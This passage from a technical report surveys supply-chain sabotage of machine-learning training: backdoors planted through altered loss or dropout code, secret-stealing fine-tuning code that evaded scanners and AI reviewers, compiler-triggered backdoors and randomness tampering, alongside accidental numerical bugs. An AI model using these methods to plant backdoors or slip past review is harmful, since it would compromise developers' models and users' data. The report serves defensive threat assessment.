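This reduced accuracy by 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points across nine combinations of model and dataset, with an average of 1.4. ResNet-18 lost 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, which is within the normal variation between runs. VGG-16, an older design, lost 2.5 points on the same data. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the difference to ResNet's shortcut connections, which let cleaner gradients pass around the disturbed layers.

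They also suggest that larger models of the same family resist the noise better, but their results don't support this. ResNet-50, which has about twice as many weights as ResNet-18, lost more accuracy on both CIFAR datasets and less only on ImageNet. The experiments therefore offer little guidance on what the same noise would do to a model thousands of times larger.

A developer who trains a model only once has no clean version to compare it with, and could easily blame a shortfall of a point or two on poor settings. Laboratories that forecast the loss of a large run from smaller ones can compare the result with the forecast. But if they used the same altered software for the smaller runs, those runs may have fallen short too, making the forecast too pessimistic to reveal the problem. Fast16 exploited the same weakness by infecting neighbouring computers.

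The paper also tests a far more destructive attack, which reverses the signs of 25 carefully chosen weights in the finished model. This cut one ResNet-50 model's accuracy on ImageNet from 89% to 0.5%. Any laboratory would notice that drop, and a laboratory with an undamaged checkpoint could recover quickly, so the attack would be a poor way to cause a long delay.

### Private data in the finished model

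Altered training code can use the same access to leak much more than a few settings. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes GradLock, an attack hidden in a training toolkit. Before training starts, GradLock copies 100 of the victim's images into the weights of the model's final layers, using one weight for each colour value of each pixel. At every later step, it sets the gradients for those weights to zero so that the optimizer doesn't change them, and the rest of the network adapts to them.

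GradLock therefore stores the data, and the model does not memorize it in the usual sense. Anyone who has the finished weights and knows where to look can recover the images almost perfectly in under a second. The images remained recognizable after the researchers rounded the weights to 8 bits, and also after they removed 30% of the weights and trained the model a little further, although the images lost some colour and became noisy.

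Storing images this way takes up a lot of room. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 values, so 100 of them occupy about 1.2 million weights. Kim and colleagues fixed the width of the final layers at 1,024 units to leave enough space. Accuracy hardly changed at that width, but it fell by more than seven percentage points in some models with narrower, deeper final layers. An attacker would therefore need some influence over the model's design, or a target that happened to have suitable final layers.

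*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* is unusual in testing whether people notice the malicious code. The researchers gave 30 final-year software students a face-recognition task and a toolkit containing GradLock. Five students tried to inspect the code, and one of them identified the malicious part with the help of an AI review tool. The paper also states that 93.3% ran the code without modifying or examining it, which is hard to reconcile with five having tried to inspect it. The students had limited knowledge of deep learning and their task was to train a model, so the result gives some idea of how casual users behave. It doesn't show whether the maintainers of a major framework, whose job includes reviewing contributions, would notice such a change.

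The setting in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* is closer to how companies use language models. When malicious code supplied with the model finds what looks like a password or access key in the victim's data, it adds a gradient that trains the model to answer an artificial question with that secret. The attacker later asks the deployed model these questions. Each answer includes a check value, which helps the attacker tell real secrets from ones the model has made up.

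The main tests used Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about 3 billion weights, and covered programming, medical questions and email summaries. The researchers planted synthetic secrets that made up about 0.37% of the text, matching the share of sensitive material in a real collection of emails. They recovered 98% to 100% of the secrets exactly, while scores on the ordinary tasks fell by no more than 3%. Three other models with 7 to 8 billion weights gave similar results.

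Recovery became less reliable as the number of secrets grew. When secrets made up 0.68% of the text, the attack recovered only 67% of them from the 3-billion-weight model and 85% from an 8-billion-weight model. In one test, the success rate also fell from nearly 100% to zero when the code no longer trained the model repeatedly on each secret it had found. The attack forces the model to memorize a small amount of material, so it could not steal a whole dataset.

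The reported loss stayed close to that of a normal run, so a developer watching the loss curve would have had little reason for suspicion. Training took 13.8% longer, which would have been easier to notice. Four automated code scanners and 30 reviews by AI models (20 by Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) raised no alerts. This is somewhat better evidence than the student experiment that an attack can survive review, but no human experts reviewed the code. The researchers concede that someone who traced by hand how data moves through the code might discover the attack.

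### What blindness costs the attacker

Automatic balancing largely makes up for the attacker's blindness when the aim is a backdoor, but blindness is a greater obstacle to quiet sabotage. (A)iSpy's threat model assumes that the saboteur does not know the model's architecture, yet its experiments used different noise settings for different models, and one model needed a different rule for when to begin. A real attacker would have to guess these settings, and might choose noise too weak to have any effect or strong enough to invite an investigation.

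Code that reads the state of training can make some of these adjustments itself. The (A)iSpy extension, for example, is designed to count the marked images it encounters and set how often to repeat them. But the attacker still receives no information about the run, and may wait months for nothing if the laboratory abandons it, changes its software or trains a different model.

An attacker who plants a backdoor or a leak has to wait until the victim releases the model, but can then find out whether the attack worked by trying the trigger, asking for the secrets or downloading the weights. Quiet sabotage needs the least outside help of any payload, but the attacker may never learn whether it worked, because a published model's scores don't show how good the model would otherwise have been.

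A blind attacker also has trouble limiting the damage to the intended victim. An altered framework could spoil the work of thousands of other users, any of whom might investigate. fast16 could avoid this because its developers knew what their target looked like. An insider avoids most of these difficulties. The ByteDance intern, if the allegations are true, could have watched the results of his changes and revised them.

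### From these experiments to a frontier laboratory

The experiments give good evidence about one term in the yardstick, the chance that a change has its intended effect once it is running. For backdoors and for small quantities of stolen data, that chance was often above 90%. The experiments did not test the earlier steps of an attack, because the researchers installed their own malicious code on their own machines, in training jobs they had chosen.

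| Experiment | Scale | What the attacker controls | What else the attack needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | Image models, and a language model with 82 million weights; two GPUs | Loss code | Inputs containing the trigger |
| Rahaman and colleagues, backdoor | Image models, mainly ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights | Runtime extension | Partner, shared secret, marked image in the data, trigger |
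| Rahaman and colleagues, stolen settings | Language models with up to 7 billion weights, fine-tuned | Runtime extension | Partner, shared secret, released weights or query access |
| Rahaman and colleagues, lower accuracy | Three image models on three datasets | Runtime extension or training code | Settings that suit the model |
| Kim and colleagues | Image models, 100 stored images; one GPU | Training toolkit | Released weights, large enough final layers |
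| *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* | Language models with 3 to 8 billion weights, fine-tuned | Code supplied with the model | Query access |

There is some evidence about how widely the last of these could reach. The researchers surveyed the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that nearly half require users to run code that comes with them. A company that fine-tunes other people's models may therefore routinely run outsiders' code. A frontier laboratory that trains its own models from scratch, with its own scripts, has much less reason to do so.

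None of the experiments involved pre-training a large language model, the first stage, in which it learns from a vast amount of text. At that scale, laboratories divide both the data and the model among thousands of chips. Code that computes an additional gradient would have to work across all of them, and a 14% slowdown would be expensive enough to attract attention. The attacks might still work, since larger models may have more room for an unwanted second task. The 8-billion-weight model held more secrets than the smaller one, but results from two model sizes are weak evidence about a model hundreds of times larger.

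A frontier model also goes through post-training, further rounds of training that turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. The altered code can keep reinforcing the backdoor if it runs in these rounds too, but if the laboratory uses different software for them, the backdoor has to persist without reinforcement. The code words in (A)iSpy lasted through five passes of clean fine-tuning and began to fade after ten. That experiment tested one deliberately simple behaviour, and post-training at a frontier laboratory is longer and more varied. None of these experiments gives a reliable estimate of how likely a backdoor planted during pre-training is to survive it.

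## Experiments that change randomness and precision

Code that adds a second loss or stores images in the weights does something no training run needs, so a careful reader could notice it. Tampering with random numbers or rounding seems easier to hide, because no particular random number is the correct one and two computers that work properly may round the same sum differently. An ordinary test would not flag changes that stay within that leeway. In researchers' experiments, some of these attacks controlled what a model learned, some only made the model worse, and a few had almost no effect.

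### What control of each random number offers

Prabhu and colleagues went through the uses of randomness in machine learning and listed what an attacker could aim for with each one.

| Use of random numbers | What an attacker who controls them could aim for |
|---|---|
| Splitting data into training and test sets | Leaving out chosen examples or classes |
| Choosing and ordering batches | Lower accuracy, slower training, a backdoor, unfair treatment of some groups |
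| Augmentation (random crops, colour shifts, blurring) | A backdoor that leaves overall accuracy intact |
| Initial weights | Lower accuracy or longer training |
| Dropout | A model that fails to learn chosen classes |
| Noise used to certify robustness | A fragile model that looks robust |
| Noise used to protect privacy | Recovery of private training data |

They also examined 13 frameworks and libraries and found little agreement on how to choose a seed. PyTorch normally takes it from the operating system, JAX makes the user supply it, and Keras uses the same fixed text unless the user changes it. Anyone who knows the seed can predict the initial weights and the batch order. Knowing the seed doesn't let an attacker control them, though, and on its own it is useful for little more than timing another attack.

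As far as Prabhu and colleagues could tell, none of the frameworks runs a full set of statistical tests on its random number generators. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX check that a given seed produces the expected numbers. This should catch a change to the generator itself, but it would not catch a dropout function that chooses which units to drop without using the generator.

### Batch order

It is not obvious that the order of the batches should matter, since the model sees the same data either way. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, explain why it does. Suppose the optimizer takes one step on batch 1 and another on batch 2. The weights end up at approximately

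θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

where θ is the starting weights, η the learning rate, g₁ and g₂ the gradients of the two batches at the starting weights, and H₂ a measure of how the second gradient changes as the weights move. If the batches swap places, the middle term stays the same and the last becomes η²H₁g₂. An attacker who controls only the order has only that last term to work with. It is small at each step, but there are many steps.

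Calculating the most harmful order directly would take a lot of computation, so the attack code instead trains a small model of its own on the batches that pass through and ranks the data by how badly this model does on it. The code leaves the order unchanged during the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then supplies the data in a harmful order, such as easiest to hardest. It needs no access to the real model and could be placed in the storage system or the operating system.

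The results depend heavily on what the attacker can rearrange. Changing the order of whole batches cut accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80% on CIFAR-10, and from 75.6% to between 51% and 54% on CIFAR-100, but made no real difference on a collection of news articles. Order alone seems to explain little of the drop on images, because in those runs the attack kept replaying the batches it had collected in the first epoch. When it drew fresh batches every epoch and changed only their order, accuracy on CIFAR-10 never fell by more than 1.7 points.

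Moving individual examples between batches was far more destructive. The image models dropped to roughly random guessing as soon as the attack began, which any developer would notice. A short attack is harder to spot. In one test, Shumailov and colleagues attacked only the tenth epoch, and the model was still about three percentage points worse at the hundredth.

They also planted a backdoor using only genuine, correctly labelled images. The attack code computes the gradient that a batch of mislabelled images containing the trigger would produce, then searches random selections of real images for a batch with a similar gradient. The model never sees the trigger in training, but its weights change roughly as if it had. The code must choose which images go into each batch, and may repeat or omit some, so reordering alone is not enough.

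With a trigger spread across the whole image, the backdoor worked 91% of the time when the attacker could compute the real model's loss, and 49% to 68%, depending on batch size, when the attacker had only a substitute model. A trigger made of nine white lines worked 22% to 34% of the time with access to the loss and 16% to 18% without it, where chance would give 10%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss reached 99% with a single pixel. An attacker who can read the loss can often change it too, and changing it would produce a more reliable backdoor with less work.

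This method would be hard to use against a frontier laboratory. Pre-training often passes over much of the text only once, so an attacker who spends the first epoch watching misses the chance to interfere. A laboratory that fixes and records the order of its data beforehand can also check that record against what the model received.

### Dropout

Dropout gives the attacker more direct influence, because it decides which parts of the network learn from which examples. *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) lets the attacker choose only which units to switch off. The altered function switches off the expected share of units and treats the remaining values as normal dropout would.

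The crudest version always drops the units with the largest values, which tend to carry the most useful information. On CIFAR-10 this reduced accuracy from 82.8% to 10.5%, about the same as guessing. A simpler attack that ignored half the images in every batch reduced accuracy by only about three points. The harm therefore depends on how the attacker biases the randomness.

Another version drops every unit for images of one class, so the model hardly learns from them. On CIFAR-100, the attacked model never recognized an apple, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 60.9% to 59.7%. The attacker can choose the class but needs the true labels, which an ordinary dropout function does not receive. An insider or a cloud provider could supply them, but someone who had altered only the dropout function in a shared framework usually could not.

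In the most subtle version, the attacker reserves a tenth of the units in one layer and lets them learn from only a handful of images of the target class, which biases the finished model towards that class. In the best run on CIFAR-100, only 47.1% of the images that the model labelled as apples were apples, down from 81.7%, while overall accuracy was slightly higher than normal. Yuan and colleagues compare this best run with an average of normal runs. They argue that an attacker can train several times and keep the result they like, which is possible for a dishonest cloud provider but not for a blind attacker.

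Another version needs no labels. It groups similar inputs and treats each group as a class, but the attacker cannot choose which class it harms.

Yuan and colleagues argue that these attacks are deniable because untampered dropout could, in principle, have produced the same choices. A more accurate reason is that usually nobody records the choices.

At the usual rate of one-half, the chance that untampered dropout would switch off every unit in a particular set of 100 is about one in 10³⁰, so a single saved record of such a step would be strong evidence of tampering. However, keeping those records for a whole run takes a lot of storage. Developers of large language models also often train without dropout, in which case this attacker has nothing to alter.

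### Certificates and generated images

Some attacks on randomness act on the finished model rather than on training. Randomized smoothing measures how far an input can change before the model's answer might change. The software adds random noise to many copies of the input and counts how often the model gives the same answer. The more often it does, the larger the distance the software certifies as safe.

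Suppose an input lies 0.5 units from a straight boundary where the model's answer changes. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the model gives the same answer about 84% of the time, and the method correctly certifies a distance of 0.5. If altered code secretly halves the noise, the answer stays the same about 98% of the time. The method still calculates with the original standard deviation, so it certifies a distance of 1.0, twice the true distance.

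Anyone who measured the spread of the noise would notice a change that crude. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, built two subtler attacks that substitute a different noise distribution. NIST's standard randomness tests, at their default settings, did not catch them. Those tests check a stream of bits for patterns, but the certificate depends on the distribution of the noise that the software generates from those bits. The attacker can steer the result, but only towards false assurance. To profit from it, someone must still attack the model after its owner has come to trust it.

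*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attacks image generators, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture that fits the user's prompt. The malicious code replaces the starting noise with noise the attacker chose. An attacker who knows the prompt in advance can find out which picture the victim will get, and in 100 trials per model the victim got exactly that picture every time.

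You et al. describe the attack in their abstract as independent of the prompt, but their results contradict this. When the attacker did not know the prompt, the similarity between images was only 0.22 to 0.28 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for untampered noise. The attack therefore influenced the picture but did not determine it. You et al. also call the attack inherently undetectable, yet a user who entered the same prompt twice would get the same picture twice and might well become suspicious.

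### Why corrupted randomness paid in cryptography

Shumailov and colleagues compare training with cryptography, where a backdoor in a random number generator can undermine a payment network. The best-known example is Dual EC DRBG, a generator that NIST standardized in 2006. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. From its secret internal state s, it derives an output from the point sQ and its next state from the point sP. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever chose the points might know a number d such that P = dQ. That person could take an output, recover sQ with a little guessing, and multiply by d:

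d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the generator's next state and therefore every later output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the NSA had arranged this, and NIST then withdrew the generator.

Juniper Networks used Dual EC in its firewalls with its own value of the constant Q. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorized code in the firewalls' software. Somebody had replaced Q in 2012, and the change had gone unnoticed for about three years. Anyone who knew the matching d and watched an encrypted connection could use random values that the firewall sent in the open to calculate the keys that came next.

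This was close to an ideal numerical attack. The altered generator still produced numbers that looked random and the firewalls still worked, so users had no reason to complain. The attacker also did not need to know anything about a particular victim. Predicting the numbers was valuable in itself because they were used as keys.

Most randomness in training isn't used to protect secrets, so an attacker gains nothing of value by predicting which units dropout will switch off or which batch comes next. To benefit, they must change the numbers in a way that alters the model, which brings back all the difficulties of a blind attack. Cryptographic sabotage gave the attacker information while the product kept working, but most sabotage of training randomness only damages the product.

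Differential privacy is the exception, because anyone who can reproduce its random noise can subtract it. The noise is added to gradients, or to the updates that users send in federated learning, so that nobody can tell from the result whether a particular person's data was included. Prabhu and colleagues describe how an attacker could reproduce the noise in TensorFlow Federated without any tampering, because the software derives the seed from the server's clock. At a precision of one microsecond, a participant who can narrow the starting time to a ten-second window has only about 10 million seeds to try. They could then remove the noise and try to reconstruct other people's data.

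Developers do not always use secure random number generators. Opacus, a privacy library for PyTorch, includes one but leaves it off by default because it is slower. An auditing tool that Prabhu and colleagues tested on Opacus reported similar numbers of privacy violations with and without the secure generator, so it could not detect the weak randomness. This is a good parallel to Juniper, but an attacker would benefit only when the target model is trained on private data with this protection, and few frontier models are.

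### An undetectable backdoor, in theory

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a Dual EC for machine learning. The attack targets a simple kind of model that passes its input through a large set of random wave functions, which stay fixed during training, and learns how to weight the results. The attacker draws the functions' random parameters from a distribution that looks like ordinary bell-curve noise but has a hidden structure in one secret direction. The training procedure and data are not tampered with. After training, anyone who knows the direction can reverse the model's answer on almost any input by shifting the input slightly along it.

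The proof holds even for inspectors who have the full model and all the training data. No efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, provided a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. This is a much stronger guarantee than passing NIST's tests, because it applies to every efficient test, including ones nobody has invented yet.

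The guarantee depends on the kind of model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one layer of random, untrained weights, under a different hardness assumption. Training a modern language model changes the weights in every layer, and their proof does not show that the hidden structure would survive this. They also assume that the inspector cannot check where the random numbers came from. If a laboratory records its seed and uses a standard generator, it can regenerate the initial weights with clean software, and the attacker's weights would not match them, however random they looked.

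### Rounding and tolerances

A laboratory can often repeat a random choice exactly, but rounding is harder to pin down. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give an example of a formula that a compiler simplifies to make it faster:

(0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 becomes 0.1x + 0.2

The original and simplified versions are equal in ordinary arithmetic. But if a computer keeps three significant digits and x is 7.04, the original version adds 0.3 to 0.704, rounds 1.004 to 1.00, and subtracts 0.1 to get 0.900. The simplified version gives 0.904. Neither result comes from a malfunction, so anyone comparing them has to accept a difference of about 0.4%.

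In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker can do inside that gap. They designed a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune and run a model. The company records intermediate results, and the customer can later have parts of the work recomputed in a protected area of the company's processors. The check compares the two sets of results and allows for rounding differences.

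The answer differed between running a model and training it. When the model ran in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, some malicious changes to its intermediate values were no larger than ordinary rounding errors, so no tolerance could reliably separate the two. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the malicious changes stood out. Jin and colleagues add that the attack would be difficult in practice even in bfloat16, because the attacker would have to calculate a new change for each request while the customer waits.

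The tolerance gave the attacker much less room in training. Jin and colleagues had to change the weights by orders of magnitude more than the rounding error, even in bfloat16, to plant a backdoor or force a chosen wrong answer. This is fairly strong evidence that an attacker could not hide a backdoor in the last digits of a training run, though it comes from fine-tuning and the attacks they tried. The conclusion also holds only if someone recomputes the training step with clean software.

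An attacker could also make the rounding coarser. In bfloat16 the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. Developers commonly avoid this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. Code that stored this copy in 16 bits without warning would discard many small updates, and training might stall or end with a worse model. But the attacker could not choose which abilities got worse, and developers make this kind of mistake themselves.

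### The compiler that activates a backdoor

Chen and colleagues show that tiny rounding differences can have a large and precise effect if somebody has prepared the model for them. In their initial tests, compiling the models changed their numerical outputs by at most about one part in a million and never changed the answer on 100 sample inputs.

To build a model that reacts to this difference, the attacker splits the model in two at an activation function, which passes on values above a threshold and blocks the rest. They design a trigger that pushes values close to the threshold, then set the threshold so that the values fall just below it in the original model and just above it in the compiled one. Finally, they train the second half to give their chosen answer whenever the values get through.

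The trigger worked 100% of the time after compilation across six models, three compilers and two types of hardware. Before compilation, it did no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. The compilers were official versions that the attacker had not modified.

The attacker did have to control almost everything else. They trained the model, published it, persuaded the victim to download and compile it, and then presented the trigger. They also needed access to the same compiler or one that behaved similarly. An attacker who can do all this could plant an ordinary backdoor, so the advantage of using the compiler is that the backdoor stays hidden from checks the victim makes before compiling. A laboratory that trains its own model from scratch is not exposed to this attack.

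Chen and colleagues also looked for accidental triggers in 100 popular models from Hugging Face and found them in 31. They started from inputs on which the model's two highest scores were almost tied, so a tiny change could switch the answer. This shows that compiling can change the answer in close cases, but not that an attacker could use it to get a chosen answer on ordinary inputs.

### Control and mere damage

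Reordering whole batches, dropping the strongest units, choosing bad initial weights and coarsening the rounding all reduce the model's overall quality, if they have any effect. They suit an attacker who wants to cause delay and does not need to predict how much. In the experiments, several of them did too much damage to work as quiet sabotage, and a weaker setting might do too little to matter.

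Every attack with a chosen effect needed more than control of the random numbers or the rounding. The batch backdoor worked well only with access to the model's loss, and the dropout attack needed labels to select a class. DiffusionHijack needed the prompt, and the compiler attack needed a model that the attacker had trained. An attacker who has altered a framework deeply enough to get the loss and labels can usually also change the gradients, which gives a stronger backdoor with a smaller trigger. Tampering with randomness is the better choice mainly for an attacker who is confined to one component, such as the data-loading code, or who wants to read private data protected only by noise they can predict.

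## Accidental numerical bugs and how long they lasted

Developers have published accounts of their accidental numerical errors, which give some idea of how long a deliberate one might go unnoticed. The cases differ in how the error was found and how much harm it had done by then.

### An average that went wrong for unequal texts

Hugging Face corrected one of the best-documented bugs, an error in gradient accumulation, in October 2024. Gradient accumulation is a way of training with large batches on a GPU that lacks the memory for them. The software splits each batch into mini-batches, computes a gradient for each and adds the gradients together before the optimizer changes the weights. *Gradient accumulation*, a Hugging Face documentation page, gives an example in which four mini-batches of 8 replace one batch of 32. Both methods should give the same result.

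This was not the case in Transformers, the company's library of language models. Suppose a batch contains two texts and the software processes them one at a time.

| | Words | Total loss | Average loss per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 10 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Long text | 90 | 180 | 2.0 |

The correct loss for the batch is the total loss divided by the total number of words:

(40 + 180) / (10 + 90) = 2.2

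The library instead took the average for each mini-batch and then averaged the two averages:

(4.0 + 2.0) / 2 = 3.0

Averaging the two averages in the table gives each word of the short text nine times as much influence on the gradient as each word of the long one, although both averages are right and the method looks reasonable. The two formulas give the same result when the texts have the same length, so a test that used such texts would have passed.

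Daniel and Michael Han (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, credit a user named Zhaofeng with discovering the problem in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. The Hans develop Unsloth, a program for fine-tuning language models. The error came to light because the loss rose when users turned accumulation on, although the setting should have made no difference. The Hans also offer a proof that the faulty loss is always too high, but it assumes that a text's total loss does not depend on its length. In the example above, the faulty average would have been too low if the short text had been easier to predict than the long one.

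Other users had seen signs of the problem. In *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, someone asked whether the averaging was wrong and was told that it was the natural extension of how the loss already worked. In *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a developer training an image-captioning model reported a first loss of 4.0953 with mini-batches of 16 and 4.0978 with mini-batches of 4. This was probably the same fault, but the difference is only 0.06%, which most people would attribute to rounding.

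The harm is hard to judge. The Hans fine-tuned the same model with and without accumulation and measured the distance between the resulting weights. It grew with the number of mini-batches, from 0.0196 to 0.0286, while rounding alone accounted for 0.0068. They did not report how large the weights were to begin with, or whether the model's answers got worse. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024) calls the effect on the loss drastic, which it could be for texts of very uneven length. Pre-training would have been largely unaffected, because developers usually cut the text into blocks of equal length.

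Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) acknowledges that the issue had been in the library "for some time". The company released a first fix within 24 hours of Unsloth's report. The correction also caused some confusion. In *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of version 4.46.1 complained that the loss was much larger with accumulation than without it.

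### Random numbers that repeated

PyTorch can prepare training data in several worker processes at once. Each worker starts as a copy of the main program, including the state of the random number generator in NumPy, a popular numerical library. Until a 2021 change to PyTorch, workers that used NumPy's generator all produced the same "random" numbers unless the user prevented it. With four workers, the same random image crops came up four times. PyTorch also normally starts new workers for each pass through the data, so the same numbers could return in every pass. Training ran without errors, but the images were less varied than the user intended.

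*Python seeds for random number generators with multiprocessing* described the problem in July 2019. In *Random seed is reset inside DataLoader?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a participant linked to an issue report and concluded that the behavior was well documented and "not a bug, just a gotcha". Another pointed out that the usual workaround still gave the same numbers in every epoch. PyTorch's own tutorial on custom datasets contained the mistake.

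Wide publicity in 2021 finally led the developers to give each worker's NumPy generator its own seed by default. They nearly introduced a similar fault in the process. According to PyTorch's *[DataLoader] Add `generate_state` for NumPy seeding*, the record of a follow-up change, one option for older versions of NumPy was to reuse the seed of Python's built-in generator. The two generators use the same algorithm, so they would have produced identical sequences.

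This error lasted at least a year and a half after someone explained it publicly, because people disagreed over whether it was a bug and whether PyTorch or NumPy was responsible. A saboteur's change might benefit from the same kind of disagreement.

### Gradients that never reached the optimizer

A more recent error was much larger. DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, can save GPU memory by keeping the optimizer's data in the computer's main memory. A change in September 2024 made it copy gradients there only after the first mini-batch of each batch. The GPU still added up the later gradients correctly, but the optimizer never received them. If a developer split each batch into eight mini-batches, seven-eighths of the data had no effect on the weights.

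*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) described the bug in April 2026, about 19 months after it entered the code. The bug affected any program that used DeepSpeed in this configuration, including the popular fine-tuning tools TRL and Llama-Factory. It may have gone unnoticed partly because the optimizer, Adam, rescales each gradient according to its recent size. The weights would therefore have kept changing at a normal-looking rate, even though each step used less information. The corrected code's average loss and gradient sizes matched those of two other implementations.

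The bug distorted published research. Several groups had compared new training methods with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. They ran supervised fine-tuning on the faulty code and the new methods on other software, which made the new methods look better by comparison. A researcher who expects the older method to do worse has little reason to investigate a poor result.

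### An obvious failure with an obscure cause

Flash attention is a fast version of the attention operation that uses much less memory. From 2023, users reported that training small GPT-2 language models with it in bfloat16 went normally for several thousand steps before the loss suddenly exploded. They could avoid this by switching to ordinary attention or 32-bit numbers, but nobody could explain it until Qiu and Yao (2025) traced the cause in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*.

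Researchers recorded the exact sequence of batches from a failed run so that they could replay it, changing one thing at a time. Using ordinary attention in just the second of the model's 12 layers prevented the failure, and so did computing one particular sum in 32 bits.

That sum multiplies a number for each word of a text by a weight of at most 1, then adds the results. When several words tied for the highest weight, the software gave each a weight of exactly 1, and in the affected part of the model their numbers were mostly negative. Many of the totals fell almost exactly halfway between two values that bfloat16 can represent, and small contributions from other words pushed them slightly closer to the more negative one. In one example, the true total was −4.70399, and the computer correctly rounded it to −4.71875 because that was slightly closer than −4.6875.

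The errors mostly had the same sign, so they pushed the weights in a similar direction from one step to the next until training collapsed. An error of 0.015 would be harmless if the signs were random, because the errors would largely cancel. After 10,000 steps, their typical total would be only about 100 times the size of one error, compared with 10,000 times if they all had the same sign.

Qiu and Yao confirmed the explanation by slightly changing the calculation so that no weight was exactly 1. The change makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with it, a small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without the explosion. They caution that they studied one failure in GPT-2, and that other models or number formats may behave differently.

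Experiments by Jin and colleagues suggested that an attacker could not hide a backdoor within normal rounding error. The flash attention case shows that errors of that size can still ruin a training run if they are biased. However, an exploding loss is about the most conspicuous result a saboteur could produce, and users found workarounds long before anyone understood the cause.

### Bugs in a model already in use

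Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in serving, which means running finished models for users. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and the other two were numerical. Anthropic introduced one of the numerical bugs on 25 August 2025, a misconfiguration on TPUs, Google's AI chips, that occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

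The other numerical bug had a longer history. Anthropic's models compute the probability of each possible next word in 16 bits, but the XLA compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits to save time. Different parts of the program could then get different results for which word was most probable, and the program sometimes excluded the most probable word. Engineers noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate compiler bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable words. For some batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results.

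The bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it, or whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic withdrew the new code for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. Its own evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because its models often recover from an isolated mistake. An increase in user complaints prompted the investigation, and the overlap between the three bugs made it harder.

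The numerical bugs lasted between 8 and 18 days, even with many people reading the output. A model in training has no customers to complain about it, and its developers expect its early answers to be poor. But the developers can stop and rerun a training step with the same inputs, whereas Anthropic's privacy rules limited its engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

### Chips that miscalculate

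Hardware sometimes produces a wrong result without any error message, which is called silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two reports from 2024. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, or about one every nine days. Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini.

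Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, paired each with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. The healthy machines agreed with one another exactly, so any difference came from faulty hardware. Some individual values were wrong by a factor of more than 100, but such errors were rare, and the overall gradient was never off by more than 5.1%.

During pre-training, the loss on every faulty machine looked the same as on the healthy one, even as the weights drifted steadily apart. The faults seldom made the finished model worse. On a reading comprehension test, a model fine-tuned on a healthy machine scored 90.8%, or 89.5% with a different random seed. Most of the faulty machines produced models that scored between 89.8% and 90.8%. On one faulty machine, however, the loss rose sharply near the end of fine-tuning and the model scored zero,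 though the same machine produced good models on two other tasks.

A checksum-based method did not detect the errors reliably, so Ma and colleagues suggest having a spare machine repeat part of the work at each step. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, describe a method that needs fewer resources. It watches for suspicious updates and recomputes the latest step when one appears, and it worked on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, deliberately injected faults into two small language models and kept training close to normal with protection that added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. In the forward pass, the effect of a fault depended heavily on its location, and errors in the part of attention that determines which words are relevant to one another had lasting effects.

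These protections would do little against altered software, since every machine runs the same code. Bad hardware gives a saboteur some cover, because engineers already expect occasional unexplained errors. That cover would not last long once they began replacing machines, since a software fault, unlike a hardware fault, would reappear on the new ones.

### Size of effect and time to discovery

| Fault | Known dates | Effect | What gave it away |
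|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging in Transformers | Noticed 2021, corrected October 2024 | Too much influence for short texts; small measured change in weights | Loss changed with a setting that should not matter |
| Repeated NumPy numbers | Described July 2019, corrected 2021 | Less varied training data | Users printed the numbers |
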